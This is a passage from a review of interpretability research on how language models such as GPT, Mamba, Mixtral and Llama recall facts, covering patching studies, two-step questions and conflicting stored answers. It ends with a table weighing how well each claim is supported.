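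Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, gave a different result. At layer 19, the chosen expert helped less than the other active one, but the pair the router selected raised the logit difference by 0.30 more than random pairs did. A layer can therefore matter without any one expert being responsible. Lu and colleagues tested only the end of the prompt, so their results don't show whether experts look up facts at the subject.

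Mamba is a more radical test because it has neither attention heads nor separate MLPs. It carries information through the text in a state that it updates at each token. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, on 400 facts. They replaced the subject of each fact with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, and then restored clean states one at a time.

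In Mamba, as in GPT, restoring hidden states had a strong effect at two sites, the last subject token and the end of the prompt. The effect at the subject token stayed strong up to layer 46. After that layer, restoring the state at the prompt's last token recovered the answer completely. The corrupted prompt named another real person instead of using noise, so noise can't have created the early site.

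Components had less distinct roles in Mamba than in transformers. The part of Mamba that moves information between tokens had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention, but no component specialised in the early site as MLPs do in Pythia. Sen Sharma and colleagues also adapted the blocking experiment. They couldn't cut the connection between two particular tokens, so they stopped a token from passing information to any later one. Blocking the relation in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject also lowered it, both in the first layers, where the model presumably assembles the name, and in layers 43 to 48. This matches the order that Geva and colleagues found.

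They suggest that reading text from left to right is enough to produce this pattern. It can't be necessary, though, because diffusion models have the same early site.

### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions like this in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since those might not need both steps.

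"Hopping Too Late" used Patchscopes to locate the steps by which models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon and then his spouse. Patchscopes is a form of patching that uses the model to describe its own states. The researcher copies a state from the prompt into a placeholder at the end of a list of names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model continues the text. If the continuation is about John Lennon, the state probably represented him.

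In LLaMA 2 13B, the state at "Imagine" produced the intermediate person or thing in 49% of correctly answered questions, first doing so at layer 7.7 on average. The state at the last token produced the final answer in 71% of them, first doing so at layer 16.9 on average. The order was the same in the other models. This is consistent with the model completing the first lookup at the song title and then doing the second at the last token, in later layers.

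The second lookup may start too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. They copied a state from a later layer back to an earlier layer at the same position, leaving more layers for the second lookup. For up to 66% of these questions, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

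This figure is an upper limit. A question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, so some of the successes could be luck. The timing of the first step is also only moderate evidence for the explanation. The step came later in wrong answers than in right ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

Two-step questions might explain why a model would keep the same knowledge at several depths. If "the spouse of John Lennon" can come up either at the start of a lookup or halfway through one, both early and later layers need access to the fact. Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths might reflect this, but the comparison is loose because those paths run through the name's tokens, whereas the second lookup happens at the end of the prompt.

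Hochman and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the states along their paths and recovered the full name in only 12.9% of first paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The model may therefore not need a state that encodes the full name "Angela Merkel" to recall that she speaks German. But their procedure changes the states along the path, which could make the names harder to recover.

### When a model has stored two answers

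Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on invented biographies, half of them about people with two conflicting universities or employers. When a model gave one of the two answers, the researchers replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with that layer's output for another person whose only stored answer was the competing one.

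At the best layer, the intervention switched the answer in 23.5% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 72.6% in Llama, with the other two models in between. The best layers were always near the end of the network. Converting intermediate states into word scores gave a similar result in GPT-2 XL. A model trained on conflicting biographies was as certain as one trained without them until layer 40 of 48, and less certain after that.

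Pham and colleagues also took activations from a second copy of each model, trained on only one of the two facts. Real facts were harder to switch this way than invented ones. Swapping activations at the best layer switched real facts in 14.1% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 42.5% in Llama. Spreading the swap over 30 selected heads in different layers worked much better, raising the figure for GPT-2 XL to 47.8%. Heads that recurred across at least half of the conflicts had a smaller effect, so the researchers found no evidence of a general mechanism for settling conflicts.

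The late location doesn't establish that the model settles the conflict there. Patching any late layer that carries an answer to the end of the prompt can switch the output if the patch comes from a source with a different answer. The researchers also left MLPs out of their swaps and didn't patch the subject's position. The model may have retrieved both universities much earlier, with their contributions competing only at the output. This would fit the additive account, in which the model gives the answer with the most combined support.

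### Claims with one or several kinds of evidence

Several methods have found the same broad route from the subject to the answer, but the evidence for how the model looks up and selects a fact depends much more on single methods.

| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The last subject token is a main source of the subject's information | Restoring states after noise or a change of subject, and blocking attention | Several methods, in transformers and Mamba |
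| Early MLPs enrich the subject's state | Restoring, freezing and zeroing MLP outputs | Several methods, but the effect depends on the corruption and measure |
| Late attention helps supply the answer | Restoring outputs, blocking attention, word scores and swaps between conflicting facts | Several methods |
| The relation reaches the last token before the subject's information | Blocking information flow in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Mamba | One method |
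| Independent contributions from subject and relation add up | Direct contributions to the logits, with a small patching check | Mainly one method |
| Alternative sets of layers can recall the same fact | Lock and isolate | One method |
| Some two-step questions fail because the second lookup starts too late | Patchscopes and copying late states to earlier layers | Two related methods in one study |

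Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. For example, Geva's and Chughtai's groups both convert internal vectors into word scores, which can miss information the model stores in another form. The early site has stronger support because it appears whether researchers corrupt the subject with noise or replace it with another real subject, and because it appears in models with very different components.
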